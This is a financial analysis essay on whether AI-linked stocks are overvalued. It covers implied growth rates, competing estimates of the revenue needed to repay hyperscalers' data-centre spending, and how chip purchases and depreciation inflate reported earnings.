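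Nvidia's value had slipped to $4.3 trillion by the time he wrote. He put the requirement for that price at about $590 billion by 2030, or growth of about 26% a year. He thought this possible and even plausible, but not probable, because competition would put pressure on both sales and margins.

Nvidia's revenue has since grown much of the way to $590 billion. In the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, sales were running at $326 billion a year, so reaching $590 billion by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 14% a year. The margin is now the weaker assumption. If competition cut it to 35%, the same $4.3 trillion would require revenue of about $890 billion, and the required growth would rise back to roughly 24% a year.

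Another cash-flow model gives a very different answer. UBS HOLT, a valuation service run by the Swiss bank UBS, put Nvidia's worth at $22 trillion when its market value was $4.46 trillion, according to The Information. On Damodaran's assumptions, $22 trillion would require revenue of about $3 trillion a year by 2030, more than nine times the current rate. HOLT's figure must rest on much longer-lasting growth or a much lower required return. Two professional estimates for one of the world's most closely studied companies differ fivefold, which shows how little cash-flow models can establish on their own. The HOLT model rates most software companies as expensive for their expected growth, though it finds that Adobe's price implies no growth at all.

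Damodaran's other example is Tesla, which at its recent net margin of 5.3% would need more than $2.2 trillion in revenue to justify its share price. Optimists reply that robots and self-driving cars would earn far higher margins, so Tesla would need less revenue. They may be right, but their valuation depends on a business that Tesla doesn't yet have.

### From implausible growth to overpriced shares

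People who use these calculations to argue that AI stocks are in a bubble usually reason like this:

1. The price is fair only if cash flow grows at the rate g.
2. Growth at the rate g is implausible.
3. So the share is overpriced.

The first premise holds only for a given required return, so the joint-hypothesis problem arises again. The calculation also treats growth as a single known number, which is a less obvious difficulty.

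The $30 share needs 10.3% annual growth if investors require a 9% return. If growth is instead uncertain, with 1.5% and 15.5% a year equally likely, the share is worth about $15.30 in the bad case and $44.60 in the good case. The average is $30, so the price is fair even though the average growth rate is only 8.5%. Growth compounds, so a good decade adds more to value than an equally bad one takes away. An analyst could therefore be right that 10.3% is implausible as a forecast and still be wrong that the share is overpriced.

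Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi (2004) used this effect to defend dot-com prices in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* They were answering a study by Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, who had argued that internet companies' earnings would have to grow implausibly fast to justify their prices. Pástor and Veronesi take a share priced at 50 times its dividend, with a required return of 20%. If growth is known, it must be 18% a year for ever to justify that price. If growth is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and every rate in the range equally likely, an average of 13.06% is enough.

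This example shows the effect at its most extreme. The growth rates range from about 6% to 19.99%. A dividend growing at 19.99% forever is worth over 7,000 times its current level to an investor who requires a 20% return. About two-thirds of the share's value comes from the top tenth of the range.

Their full model compares market value with book value, the shareholders' stake as recorded in the accounts. In it, a company's unusually high profits fade slowly, and competitors can wipe out the rest at any moment. The two economists asked how uncertain investors would have to be to justify the Nasdaq index at its peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. The index had stood at 1,114 in August 1996 and was back there by October 2002. They found that the uncertainty needed was high but believable, because it would make share prices about as volatile as they were. They also point to signs that uncertainty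 did rise in the late 1990s, such as a wider spread of profitability among Nasdaq companies and stronger price reactions to earnings announcements.

Volatility is weak support, though, because irrational trading also makes prices volatile. Pástor and Veronesi say that investors were not fully rational, and they don't rule out psychological explanations. They argue only that the prices don't require one. For AI stocks in 2026, their work means that a high implied growth rate isn't enough to show overpricing. That also takes an argument that the chance of spectacular success is smaller than the price implies. The uncertainty effect is strongest when investors demand little extra return for holding shares, and the excess CAPE yield of about 0.1% suggests that they demand little now.

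Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applied the theory to AI and predicted that the valuation ratios of AI-linked shares would fall as the technology's economic importance became clearer. This could happen without bad news. If the $30 company turned out to be growing at exactly the 8.5% that investors had expected on average, its share price would drop to about $26, because the chance of 15.5% growth would be gone. The S&P 500's forward ratio has fallen since that article appeared, as the theory suggests, but higher bond yields could account for most of the drop.

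### When a technology moves unusually fast

The second premise, that the required growth is implausible, usually rests on history. Few large companies have grown by more than 20% a year for a decade. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy can reply that no past technology is comparable. AI systems have improved very quickly, and Nvidia's sales have already made one demanding target look much less demanding. *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Goldman's economists think AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years and eventually raise GDP and company earnings by about 15%.

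That reply partly answers anyone who extrapolates from past growth rates, but it's a weaker reason to buy shares, because fast growth across the whole economy tends to raise discount rates too. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and companies with good projects want to borrow more, so interest rates rise. In the standard textbook model, an extra percentage point of expected consumption growth raises interest rates by a point or more, though the link is looser in real data.

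Suppose AI raises both a company's growth and the return investors require by 1.5 percentage points for ten years. The two effects cancel almost exactly, so the $30 share is still worth about $30. If the required return stays higher for longer than growth does, the share is worth less than before. A share gains value only if the company's cash flow growth rises by more than the required return, so even a large AI boom could leave the average share no more valuable.

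Risk can also raise the discount rate. Wang and Chen note that AI companies' cash flows may be tied closely to the investment cycle, energy prices and hopes for productivity across the economy. Investors can diversify away the risk that one chip maker loses to another, but not the risk that AI disappoints everywhere at once, so they should want a higher return for bearing that second risk. Raising the required return from 9% to 10% raises the growth implied by the $30 share price from 10.3% to 12.6%.

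### How good long-term growth forecasts are

Investors rarely work out implied growth themselves. Many rely on analysts' forecasts of each company's earnings growth over the next three to five years. If those forecasts were too high for the companies with the best prospects, share prices that implied the same growth would be too high as well.

In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) ranked US companies by analysts' long-term growth forecasts in December of every year from 1981 to 2015 and split them into ten equal groups. Analysts expected earnings to grow by 38% a year in the top group and 4% in the bottom one. Over the following year, shares in the top group returned an average of 3%, and those in the bottom group 15%. The top group was also riskier by the usual measures and did worse in market downturns, which makes it harder to explain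 its low returns as something investors accepted in exchange for safety.

The top group's earnings per share had grown by about 56% over the previous three years, or 16% a year, so analysts were forecasting growth at more than double that rate. Growth then slowed, and analysts cut their forecasts, even for companies that had received no bad news. The cuts were sharpest in the first year.

The analysts were partly right, since most of the companies that went on to do exceptionally well, which the study calls future "Googles", were in the top group. But they overestimated how many there were. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters react to news about twice as strongly as they should. This directly challenges the uncertainty defence, because an uncertain company is valuable for its chance of becoming the next Google, and analysts tend to overstate that chance.

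The evidence fits some AI stocks much better than others. The average company in the top group had been listed for about seven years and was worth $1.6 billion, and nearly a third were losing money. Nvidia and Microsoft are very different from those companies, and analysts' forecasts for the largest companies have been too low more often than too high in 2026. Palantir is a closer match, and so are the model developers now coming to the stock market. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June 2026 at a value of $2.2 trillion without ever having made a profit. Sherwood News counted at least 17 analysts who then published ratings on it, and all but one recommended buying. The return gap is also no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences in profitability, though that may only mean that unprofitable companies are the ones investors overrate.

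### Who gets the gains

Even if AI delivers extraordinary growth, shareholders of today's listed companies must receive enough of it to justify the share prices. They are competing for it with customers, new entrants and owners of private companies.

Goldman's Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang estimated the extra profit that AI could bring US companies as a whole and compared it with the rise in the value of AI-related companies since November 2022. In November 2025, they put the present value of those profits at $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. AI-related companies had gained more than $19 trillion in market value. By July 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026), the profit estimate had risen to about $9 trillion and the gain in market value to about $27 trillion.

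A rough calculation shows what drives such an estimate. US output is about $30 trillion a year. Suppose AI gradually adds 15% to it over ten years, and companies keep 13% of the extra output as profit, the same share they keep of GDP now. If the economy otherwise grows 4% a year and investors require a 9% return, the extra profits are worth about $10 trillion today. For them to be worth $27 trillion with the other assumptions unchanged, companies would have to keep about 35% of the extra output.

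That isn't impossible, and part of the $27 trillion gain has nothing to do with AI, because the hyperscalers' older businesses have grown too. But in November 2025 the rise in the value of chip companies and private model developers alone exceeded Goldman's central estimate, and little besides AI explains that rise. Wilson and Chang say the gains and the estimate can still be reconciled with "increasingly optimistic assumptions", mainly that AI companies keep an unusually large share of the benefits. They also think the gap between prices and plausible profits is less obvious today than it was in late 1999 and early 2000.

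It is harder to use uncertainty to explain away the result of this economy-wide check. Suppose five developers are competing for a market that only one will win, and each has an equal chance. Each is worth a fifth of the eventual winner's value, so together they are worth as much as the winner will be. If investors give each one a 40% chance, each price looks defensible by itself, but the total is twice the winner's value. Not knowing who will win makes each company a risky investment but doesn't raise the combined value of the five. Only uncertainty about the size of the whole market can do that, and the midpoint of Goldman's November 2025 range was $12 trillion, well short of the $19 trillion gain.

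Wilson and Chang call this error the fallacy of aggregation. Damodaran calls it the "big market delusion" and applied the idea to companies that own large language models. In November 2025, he estimated that investors valued the models at $1.5 trillion or more in total, on combined revenue of less than $100 billion. He expected one or two big winners and thought the rest could not all justify their prices. Investors then valued OpenAI at about 38 times its revenue over the previous year. That multiple has since fallen to about 17 because revenue has grown faster than the valuation. Goldman Sachs reached a similar view of the listed giants in its outlook for 2026, citing a "diminishing probability" that all of today's leaders would earn enough to reward their investors.

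Competition affects how much of the benefit from AI goes to customers. If several companies offer models of similar quality, they will cut prices until most of the benefit goes to users, and GDP can rise by 15% while the developers earn ordinary returns. If one company stays far ahead, or a shortage of chips lasts for years, suppliers keep more. Wilson and Chang warn that investors may be counting on a shortage that won't last, since building data centres is producing a good part of the profits that support share prices. They expect strong earnings for the next two or three years but are much less sure about later years, which matters when most of a share's value lies beyond year ten.

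Some gains have gone to the owners of companies that weren't listed on any stock exchange. Goldman's $19 trillion included almost $1 trillion for the three largest private model developers. Listed companies own part of this. Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, invested in Anthropic in November 2025. Most other shareholders could not buy in directly until Anthropic listed a year later. Those who bought on the first day paid a price that already included the growth other investors expected, so they will earn more than an ordinary return only if Anthropic grows faster than that.

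## The revenue needed to repay AI capital spending

Shareholders can profit from AI only after their companies have paid for the data centres. The four largest cloud and data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers, spent about $411 billion in 2025. Quartz (2026) puts their 2024 total at $224 billion. If customers don't pay enough to justify this spending, the companies have overinvested and will eventually cut the spending that Nvidia's profits depend on.

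### What the companies plan to spend

The companies updated their plans when they reported third-quarter results in October 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) keeps a running tally in *Follow the CAPEX*. The last column below scales the ratios that Landoni and Wang calculated from the July plans.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | October plan as a share of 2025 revenue |
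|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | 31% |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | 48–51% |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | about 60% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | 67–72% |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | |

The four companies' combined spending plans are slightly below July's $720–745 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its plan by the same amount because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. That leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, so spending should level off near the third quarter's pace.

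Other totals for 2026 are higher because they include more. FactSet's July estimate of nearly $800 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), counts customer prepayments and finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, adds Oracle to the four companies and gets more than $800 billion.

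Some of this capital spending isn't for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses and delivery networks, and all three cloud companies need servers for ordinary storage and software. Microsoft's total includes finance leases, and its accounting for them changed during the year. Goldman Sachs estimates spending on AI alone at $765 billion in 2026, but that figure covers the whole industry. Goldman derives it from forecasts of Nvidia's sales, so it can't show whether customers want the capacity.

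### The payback condition

A data centre pays for itself if its yearly revenue covers three things: operating costs such as power and staff, depreciation, and the return that investors require. Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life. Write K for the money spent, D for yearly depreciation, r for the required return and m for the fraction of revenue left after operating costs. The revenue R that the owner needs each year is then

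R = (D + r × K) / m

Suppose a data centre costs $100 and lasts ten years, so depreciation is $10 a year. If investors want a 10% annual return on the $100 and half of revenue goes on operating costs, the data centre needs revenue of (10 + 10) / 0.5, or $40 a year. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Required return | 25% of revenue left after operating costs | 50% left | 75% left |
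|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | $40 | $27 |
| 20% | $120 | $60 | $40 |

Nobody knows yet which cell of the table will describe AI data centres. Most published estimates differ because they are based on different cells, and some differ because they use different definitions of revenue.

### Two estimates for the same money

The best-known sceptical calculation is by the fund manager Harris Kupperman, in *Global Crossing Is Reborn…* (Kuppy's Korner, August 2025). He took data-centre spending of $400 billion for 2025 and an average life of ten years, which gives depreciation of $40 billion a year. He assumed that 25% of revenue would be left after operating costs, so AI would need $160 billion of revenue a year to cover depreciation. A 20% return on the spending would require another $80 billion a year after operating costs, which raises the revenue needed to $480 billion. He estimated AI revenue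 at the time at $15–20 billion. For scale, he noted that Netflix took in $39 billion in 2024 and Microsoft's Office 365 took in $95 billion.

Boston Consulting Group's October 2026 estimate of the revenue needed is much lower. The firm estimated that one gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs $42.1 billion to build and needs $15 billion of revenue a year to cover operating costs, depreciation and the cost of capital. Landoni and Wang applied both methods to $732.5 billion, the midpoint of the July spending plans. Kupperman's method gives about $879 billion of revenue a year and Boston Consulting Group's about $261 billion. Using October's slightly lower plans changes each result by less than 1%. If a quarter of the spending isn't for AI, both results fall by a quarter.

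Kupperman estimates that each dollar of spending requires $1.20 of annual revenue, while Boston Consulting Group estimates 36 cents. Landoni and Wang suspect that Kupperman's margin is too low and his required return too high. They don't break down the $15 billion of annual revenue behind Boston Consulting Group's figure, but fairly ordinary assumptions reproduce it. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost. If that equipment lasts six years and the rest lasts twenty, the owner must recover about $8.1 billion a year in equal payments to earn 10% a year on the $42.1 billion. Revenue of $15 billion covers that if 54% of it remains after operating costs.

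On these assumptions, the owner needs to recover 19 cents a year for each dollar spent. Kupperman wants 30 cents, which makes the revenue needed about 1.6 times as large. His lower margin has a bigger effect, since keeping 25% of revenue instead of 54% multiplies the revenue needed by about 2.2. Together, these two differences account for the whole gap.

Kupperman wrote of his 25% margin, "Why 25%?? I have no idea." He justified it by the price of electricity and of skilled staff, but running a data centre costs far less than his method implies. His method gives revenue of about $50 billion a year from each gigawatt, with operating costs of $38 billion. A gigawatt running non-stop for a year uses less than $0.9 billion of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The 25% only makes sense if revenue means all that final customers pay for AI, and if the costs include research, sales and salaries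 at the companies that develop the models and applications. Boston Consulting Group's $15 billion looks like the income of whoever owns the data centre.

The two estimates partly measure different things, so both could be roughly right. If developers and software firms spent half of what customers paid them on computing, customers would have to pay $522 billion for data centres to receive $261 billion. Even $522 billion is well below $879 billion, so some disagreement about margins and returns remains.

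Kupperman's arithmetic has two flaws, which nearly cancel out. He assumes that buildings last 30 years, power and cooling systems ten, and chips three to five. With his own split of the costs, those lifespans give yearly depreciation of about $54 billion, not $40 billion. But he also charges the 20% return on the full $400 billion every year, even after investors have recovered much of that money through depreciation. Level payments of $120 billion for ten years are a return of about 27%. Correcting both flaws lowers the revenue he says is needed from $480 billion to about $450 billion.

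*An AI Addendum*, Kupperman's follow-up post on Kuppy's Korner, raised the revenue needed to break even on 2025's spending from $160 billion to between $320 billion and $480 billion. He revised the estimate after people in the industry told him that whole facilities go out of date in three to ten years, though how long the equipment lasts is disputed. Kupperman also disclosed that his funds held bets against AI, so he stood to gain if readers believed him.

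### Lifetime totals and single years

Several larger numbers are in circulation, and they cover different amounts of building over different periods.

| Estimate | What the revenue must pay for | Revenue needed | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kupperman's method | The four hyperscalers' spending in 2026 | $879 billion | Each year for ten years |
| Boston Consulting Group's ratio | The same spending | $261 billion | Each year of operation |
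| Cahn | Data-centre spending in 2026 | $1.5 trillion | Total over the assets' lifetime |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | US capacity built by 2032 | $3.55 trillion | Each year, once fully running |
| Bain | AI infrastructure worldwide | $6 trillion | The year 2031 |

David Cahn, a venture investor, has used the same method to estimate the revenue needed to repay AI capital spending since September 2023, when his estimate was $200 billion. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) doubles Nvidia's expected yearly data-centre sales, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubles the result so that the cloud company and the AI company together keep a 50% margin, which gives $1.5 trillion. Doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expect hyperscalers to spend in 2026 gives the same answer.

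Cahn's $1.5 trillion is a lifetime total. Spread over six years, it is $250 billion a year, close to Boston Consulting Group's figure. His test is lenient because it counts revenue in the sixth year as much as revenue in the first. He puts the total for all spending since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 at about $3 trillion. He expects the chip-based version of the test to understate the problem as memory prices rise and cloud companies install chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

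Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, looks at the whole American construction pipeline instead of one year's spending. The central case in his October model has 188 gigawatts of new capacity running by 2032, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). That capacity would need $3.55 trillion in revenue a year, or about $19 billion a gigawatt, assuming a 10% return, a 50% margin after operating costs and a six-year life for computing equipment. The requirement rises to $5.38 trillion if the margin is only a third, or to $5.7 trillion if the equipment lasts three years.

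Bain & Company, another consultancy, published the largest estimate in September 2026. According to Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 and assumes that capital spending should be about 25% of revenue, which implies $6 trillion in annual revenue. The 25% is a rule of thumb for what a cloud business can sustain, and the calculation doesn't include a return on capital. All four hyperscalers now put more than a quarter of their revenue into capital spending. At 50%, the same spending would require only $3 trillion in revenue, although a company can't spend half its revenue on equipment for long unless it's growing very fast.

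Bain used the same ratio in 2025, when it expected spending of more than $500 billion a year by 2030 and a revenue requirement of $2 trillion, Tom's Hardware reported. It expected the industry to fall $800 billion short. The requirement has since tripled because the spending forecast has tripled. Bain now expects existing kinds of product to bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion by 2031, most of it from businesses, which leaves a gap of at least $4.2 trillion. Advertising in chatbots, self-driving vehicles and other automation, and robots and simulations could supply about $1.5 trillion of that. The remaining $2.7 trillion or so would have to come from products that nobody sells yet, such as AI-designed drugs.

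Some optimists estimate that much less revenue is needed. According to *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year* (Dubach, 2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated that hyperscalers would need about $1 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030 to earn 10% on cumulative spending of $4.8 trillion. That is 21 cents a year per dollar spent. Owners need 19 cents of it for depreciation and a 10% return, which would leave about 2 cents for power, staff and research. Dubach points out that the firm manages billions of dollars of investments that benefit from optimism about AI.

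### How much customers pay for AI today

There is no official figure for total AI revenue. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, estimates it at roughly $150 billion a year. The two largest model developers account for most of that. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, which Xinhua reports was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Cahn repeats rumours that Anthropic's was about $60 billion in July.

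These two numbers are not comparable, because the companies count sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer can report $100 in revenue and a $20 cost (gross reporting), or only the $80 it receives as revenue (net reporting). Its profit is the same either way.

In September 2026, many news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. The correction lowered OpenAI's reported revenue by 29%, to $50 billion, although its customers were paying as much as before. Investors value the company at 17 times its net revenue, or 12 times its gross revenue. Ranking Anthropic's $60 billion above OpenAI's $50 billion compares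 a gross figure with a net one.

A second mistake is to count one customer's dollar several times as it moves along the supply chain. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* traces this chain from the model developers, who collect subscriptions and usage fees, to the cloud companies that sell them computing. Suppose a business pays $100 for a coding tool. The toolmaker pays a model developer $60, the developer pays a cloud company $40, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $25. Together the four companies report $225 of AI revenue, but the customer paid only $100. If the cloud company also sells the model on the developer's behalf and both report the full sale price as revenue, the total is even higher.

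Adding up the revenue of every layer makes the spending look easier to repay than it is. Nvidia's data-centre sales, which were running at about $300 billion a year in early 2026, should be counted as spending, because its customers have to earn that money back. The $100 that final customers pay should be compared with Kupperman's and Cahn's requirements, and the $40 that reaches the cloud company with Boston Consulting Group's.

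AI revenue has grown faster than Kupperman expected. In August 2025 he wrote that it would have to grow about tenfold, to $160 billion, to cover the depreciation on that year's data centres, and he doubted that the world could pay so much. About a year later it had grown roughly eightfold or more, depending on whether one uses Tunguz's count or Kupperman's. But by Kupperman's method, companies would need another $293 billion a year in revenue to cover depreciation on the data centres they are building in 2026, and far more to give investors a return.

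If the four companies stopped building at the end of 2026, their spending since the start of 2024 would total about $1.37 trillion. Boston Consulting Group's ratio would require about $490 billion a year in AI revenue, and Kupperman's about $1.6 trillion. To rise from $150 billion to $490 billion in three years, AI revenue would have to grow by 48% a year. Customers would need to pay somewhat more than $490 billion in total, since developers and software firms keep some of the money. Reaching $1.6 trillion in five years would take growth of about 61% a year. If businesses paid an average of $5,000 a year for each worker who used AI, $490 billion would require 98 million workers and $1.6 trillion would require 320 million, about twice the number of people employed in the United States.

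Recent growth makes the lower target look achievable. Tunguz gives growth rates of 37% for Amazon's cloud business, 43% for Microsoft's and 82% for Google's. Microsoft also reported more cash than analysts had expected in October, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). However, the cloud growth rates include ordinary cloud services and sales to model developers, who can pay for computing with investors' money for a while. OpenAI's revenue was also flat from September to November, when a growth rate of 48% a year would have required an increase of about 7%.

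### Shortages, agents and defensive spending

Defenders of the spending mostly accept that the revenue needed is large. They argue that companies can't build fast enough to overshoot demand, that AI agents are creating demand on a new scale, and that part of the benefit never appears in AI revenue.

Electricity is the main physical limit on building data centres. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put American data-centre capacity at about 50 gigawatts, with another 36 under construction, and reported that grid connections and permits can take several years. The capacity he expects by 2032 would use about as much electricity as all American homes do now. Landoni and Wang also list water, supply chains and zoning rules as constraints. If companies can complete only part of what they have announced, they will need less revenue to repay their spending. When Van Nieuwerburgh updated his model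 in October, his estimate of investment through 2032 fell from $10.3 trillion to nearly $9 trillion.

Shortages limit how much capacity companies can open, but they limit waste less. Chips bought for a building without power still age before they can be used. Accenture (2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt site costs between $3.4 billion and $5.5 billion, and that a one-year delay postpones more than $1 billion of revenue. Microsoft's late deliveries in October therefore point to strong demand but also to a lower return on whatever it has already bought.

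Andreessen Horowitz reported in January that AI chips were running at about 80% of capacity, as Dubach notes. But Bain's David Crawford thinks companies are building well ahead of demand. Both can be right, because demand can exceed what today's data centres supply and still fall short of what those now under construction will supply. Van Nieuwerburgh accepts that "today's shortage can support attractive pricing" but doubts that it is any guide to prices after the new capacity opens.

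Rental prices strongly affect whether investors are repaid, because most of a data centre's costs are fixed once it is built. In the reconstruction of Boston Consulting Group's estimate, a gigawatt of capacity brings in $15 billion of revenue and costs $6.9 billion to operate, leaving $8.1 billion to repay investors. If a glut cut rental prices by 30%, revenue would fall to $10.5 billion and only $3.6 billion would be left, less than half of what investors need. The owner would still run the data centre to earn that $3.6 billion, so the glut would last. Utilisation rates would not show the problem, since the chips could be just as busy at the lower price.

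Prices of AI output have been falling, and in Catalyst, the returns on data centres depend on whether costs fall faster than prices. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. If the price of a token halves, customers must use twice as many for revenue to stay the same.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are the best reason to expect that much use. An agent that works on a program for several hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers a question. Cahn attributes the faster spending in 2026 to agents, and he thinks AI coding offers a clearer way to earn back the money than anything available when he began his series. He still thinks it will take another breakthrough of that size for revenue to repay the spending.

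Companies spend much more on skilled employees than on software, so developers can also charge more for an agent that does an employee's work than for a product that assists the employee. One fund made this argument to Kupperman after his first post. He agreed that this would happen eventually, but expected it long after today's chips were obsolete. He was probably too pessimistic about the timing, because Anthropic's revenue has since grown to tens of billions of dollars, much of it from coding, which is skilled work. Competition between developers could still lower prices, leaving customers with much of the saving on labor.

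Some AI spending protects existing businesses. If people start asking chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine, Alphabet has to offer a good chatbot or lose advertising. The revenue it keeps will appear in its accounts as search revenue, not AI revenue. Meta's spending on AI that chooses advertisements is similar. A payback test based only on AI sales will therefore understate the return on these companies' spending. Kupperman raised this objection to his own argument and noted that hyperscalers have long subsidised loss-making products to keep customers.

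Defensive spending can be sensible and still leave shareholders worse off than before the threat appeared. The company in the earlier example is worth $500 billion, of which $100 billion is cash. Suppose a rival's AI will cut the value of the company's existing business from $400 billion to $250 billion unless the company spends the cash on data centres, which will bring in no new customers. The company will be worth $350 billion if it does nothing and $400 billion if it builds, so building is the right decision. It will still have lost a fifth of its value, and investors who value the data centres as a source of growth will pay too much for its shares.

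## How AI spending becomes reported profit

AI capital spending affects reported profits, and therefore every ratio of share price to profit, so spending and valuation data are not separate evidence about AI stocks. A chip maker books a sale at once, while its customer spreads the cost over years as depreciation, so a jump in spending raises their combined profits at first and lowers them later.

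### One purchase in two sets of accounts

Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips that cost the supplier $40 billion to make. The supplier reports a profit of $60 billion straight away. The buyer expects the chips to last five years, so it records a cost of $20 billion a year. In the first year, the two companies' combined profit rises by $40 billion, even if no customer has paid for anything the chips produce.

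If the buyer then orders no more chips, the supplier's $60 billion profit does not recur, while the buyer's $20 billion annual charge continues for four more years. Over all five years, the purchase lowers combined profit by $40 billion, which is what the chips cost to make, but the gain is reported in the first year.

A 60% pre-tax margin is realistic for Nvidia, since the 53% that Damodaran used is after tax. The early gain may be larger in practice, because part of the supplier's $40 billion of costs is profit for the firms that make its chips and memory.

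This accounting follows the rules. The buyer will use the chips for years, so it makes sense to set their cost against the revenue of those years. But profits drop when the orders stop, even if the investment succeeds. To earn 10% a year on the purchase, the buyer needs about $26 billion a year after operating costs for five years. In the example, the purchase would then add about $66 billion to combined profit in the first year and only $6 billion in each of the next four.

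Hyperscalers buy chips every year, so depreciation charges accumulate. If the buyer spends $100 billion annually, depreciation reaches $60 billion in the third year and cancels the supplier's profit. From the fifth year it is $100 billion, and combined profit is $40 billion lower than if nobody had bought any chips. Only growth in orders postpones this. On these assumptions, and excluding any AI revenue, purchases have to grow by about 35% a year to keep combined profit from falling below its level before the purchases began. The four hyperscalers' plans imply growth of about 78% in 2026. If purchases had grown at that rate for several years, they would add about $17 billion to combined profit for every $100 billion spent that year.

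The gain also depends on who designs the chips. If the buyer designs its own and pays only the $40 billion it costs to make them, no supplier reports a profit on them, and combined profit falls by $8 billion in the first year. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its fleet. A move to in-house chips would lower reported profits across the industry even if demand for computing kept growing.

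### What happens to the price-to-earnings ratio

Together, the two companies' older businesses earn $200 billion a year, and investors value them at 20 times that, or $4 trillion. In the year of a single $100 billion purchase, the companies' combined profit is $240 billion. If their shares rise by 10%, to $4.4 trillion, the price-to-earnings ratio falls from 20 to 18.3, so the shares look cheaper than they did before the rise.

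If the chips never earn anything, however, the purchase has left the two companies $40 billion worse off. They are then worth $3.96 trillion, so their shares are 11% too expensive. The price-to-earnings ratio shows this only a year later, after the orders have stopped, when profit is $180 billion and the ratio at the same share price is 24.4.

A ratio based on ten years of earnings rises instead. One year's extra $40 billion adds only $4 billion to the ten-year average, so when the shares rise to $4.4 trillion, the ratio goes from 20 to 21.6. The S&P 500's forward ratio and CAPE have diverged in much the same way in 2026, though spending on data centres can't explain the whole gap, since profits have grown in other industries too.

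Investors can make a larger mistake in valuing the supplier alone. If they value its extra $60 billion in profit at 20 times earnings, a single order adds $1.2 trillion to its market value. Applying the same ratio to the buyer's depreciation reduces the buyer's value by only $400 billion, so the two companies together gain $800 billion in market value from a sale between them.

### A bubble in earnings

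In March 2026, John Higgins of Capital Economics also distinguished a bubble in valuations from one in earnings. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his finding that technology companies' price-to-earnings ratios had fallen since about October 2025 to their lowest since the pandemic. Judged by valuations, the bubble could be considered over. But profits had risen so fast that "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves", which Higgins called rare. The Next Web calls these a "stock bubble" and a "fundamental bubble". A fundamental bubble bursts when earnings stop growing, whatever the price-to-earnings ratio.

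Higgins saw two ways for that to happen. Customers might want less AI than companies expect, or a weak economy might cut AI suppliers' profits even if demand for AI held up. The worked example shows a third way. Even if no customer loses interest in AI, combined profit falls when orders level off, because the supplier's profit stops rising while the buyer's charges keep accumulating.

An earnings bubble differs from the bubbles in the first section, which involved only prices. Nvidia did earn more than $120 billion in its 2026 financial year, and its customers paid. Its shares are above fundamental value only if investors expect too much of that profit to recur. If they understand that the profit is temporary, they will pay a low multiple of it, as they often do for memory-chip makers at the top of a cycle.

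It's hard to tell from Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio whether investors have ignored the danger of a slump in orders or already allowed for it. Nvidia trades at 18 times expected earnings. Assuming a 10% required return and that all profit is paid out, that price is fair if profits grow by about 4.4% a year forever. It is also fair if profits grow by 50% a year for two more years, halve because of a severe slump in orders, and then grow by 4% a year.

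### How long a chip lasts

The gap between a supplier's profit and a buyer's cost depends on the useful life that the buyer's managers choose for its chips. The table shows how their combined profit changes when the buyer spends $100 billion every year and no AI revenue has arrived.

| Year | Three-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$27 billion | +$40 billion | +$43 billion |
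| 2 | −$7 billion | +$20 billion | +$27 billion |
| 3 | −$40 billion | 0 | +$10 billion |
| 4 | −$40 billion | −$20 billion | −$7 billion |
| 5 | −$40 billion | −$40 billion | −$23 billion |
| 6 | −$40 billion | −$40 billion | −$40 billion |

All three columns end at the same figure, but a longer useful life delays the cost. Combined profit stays above its old level for three years with a six-year life, compared with one year with a three-year life.

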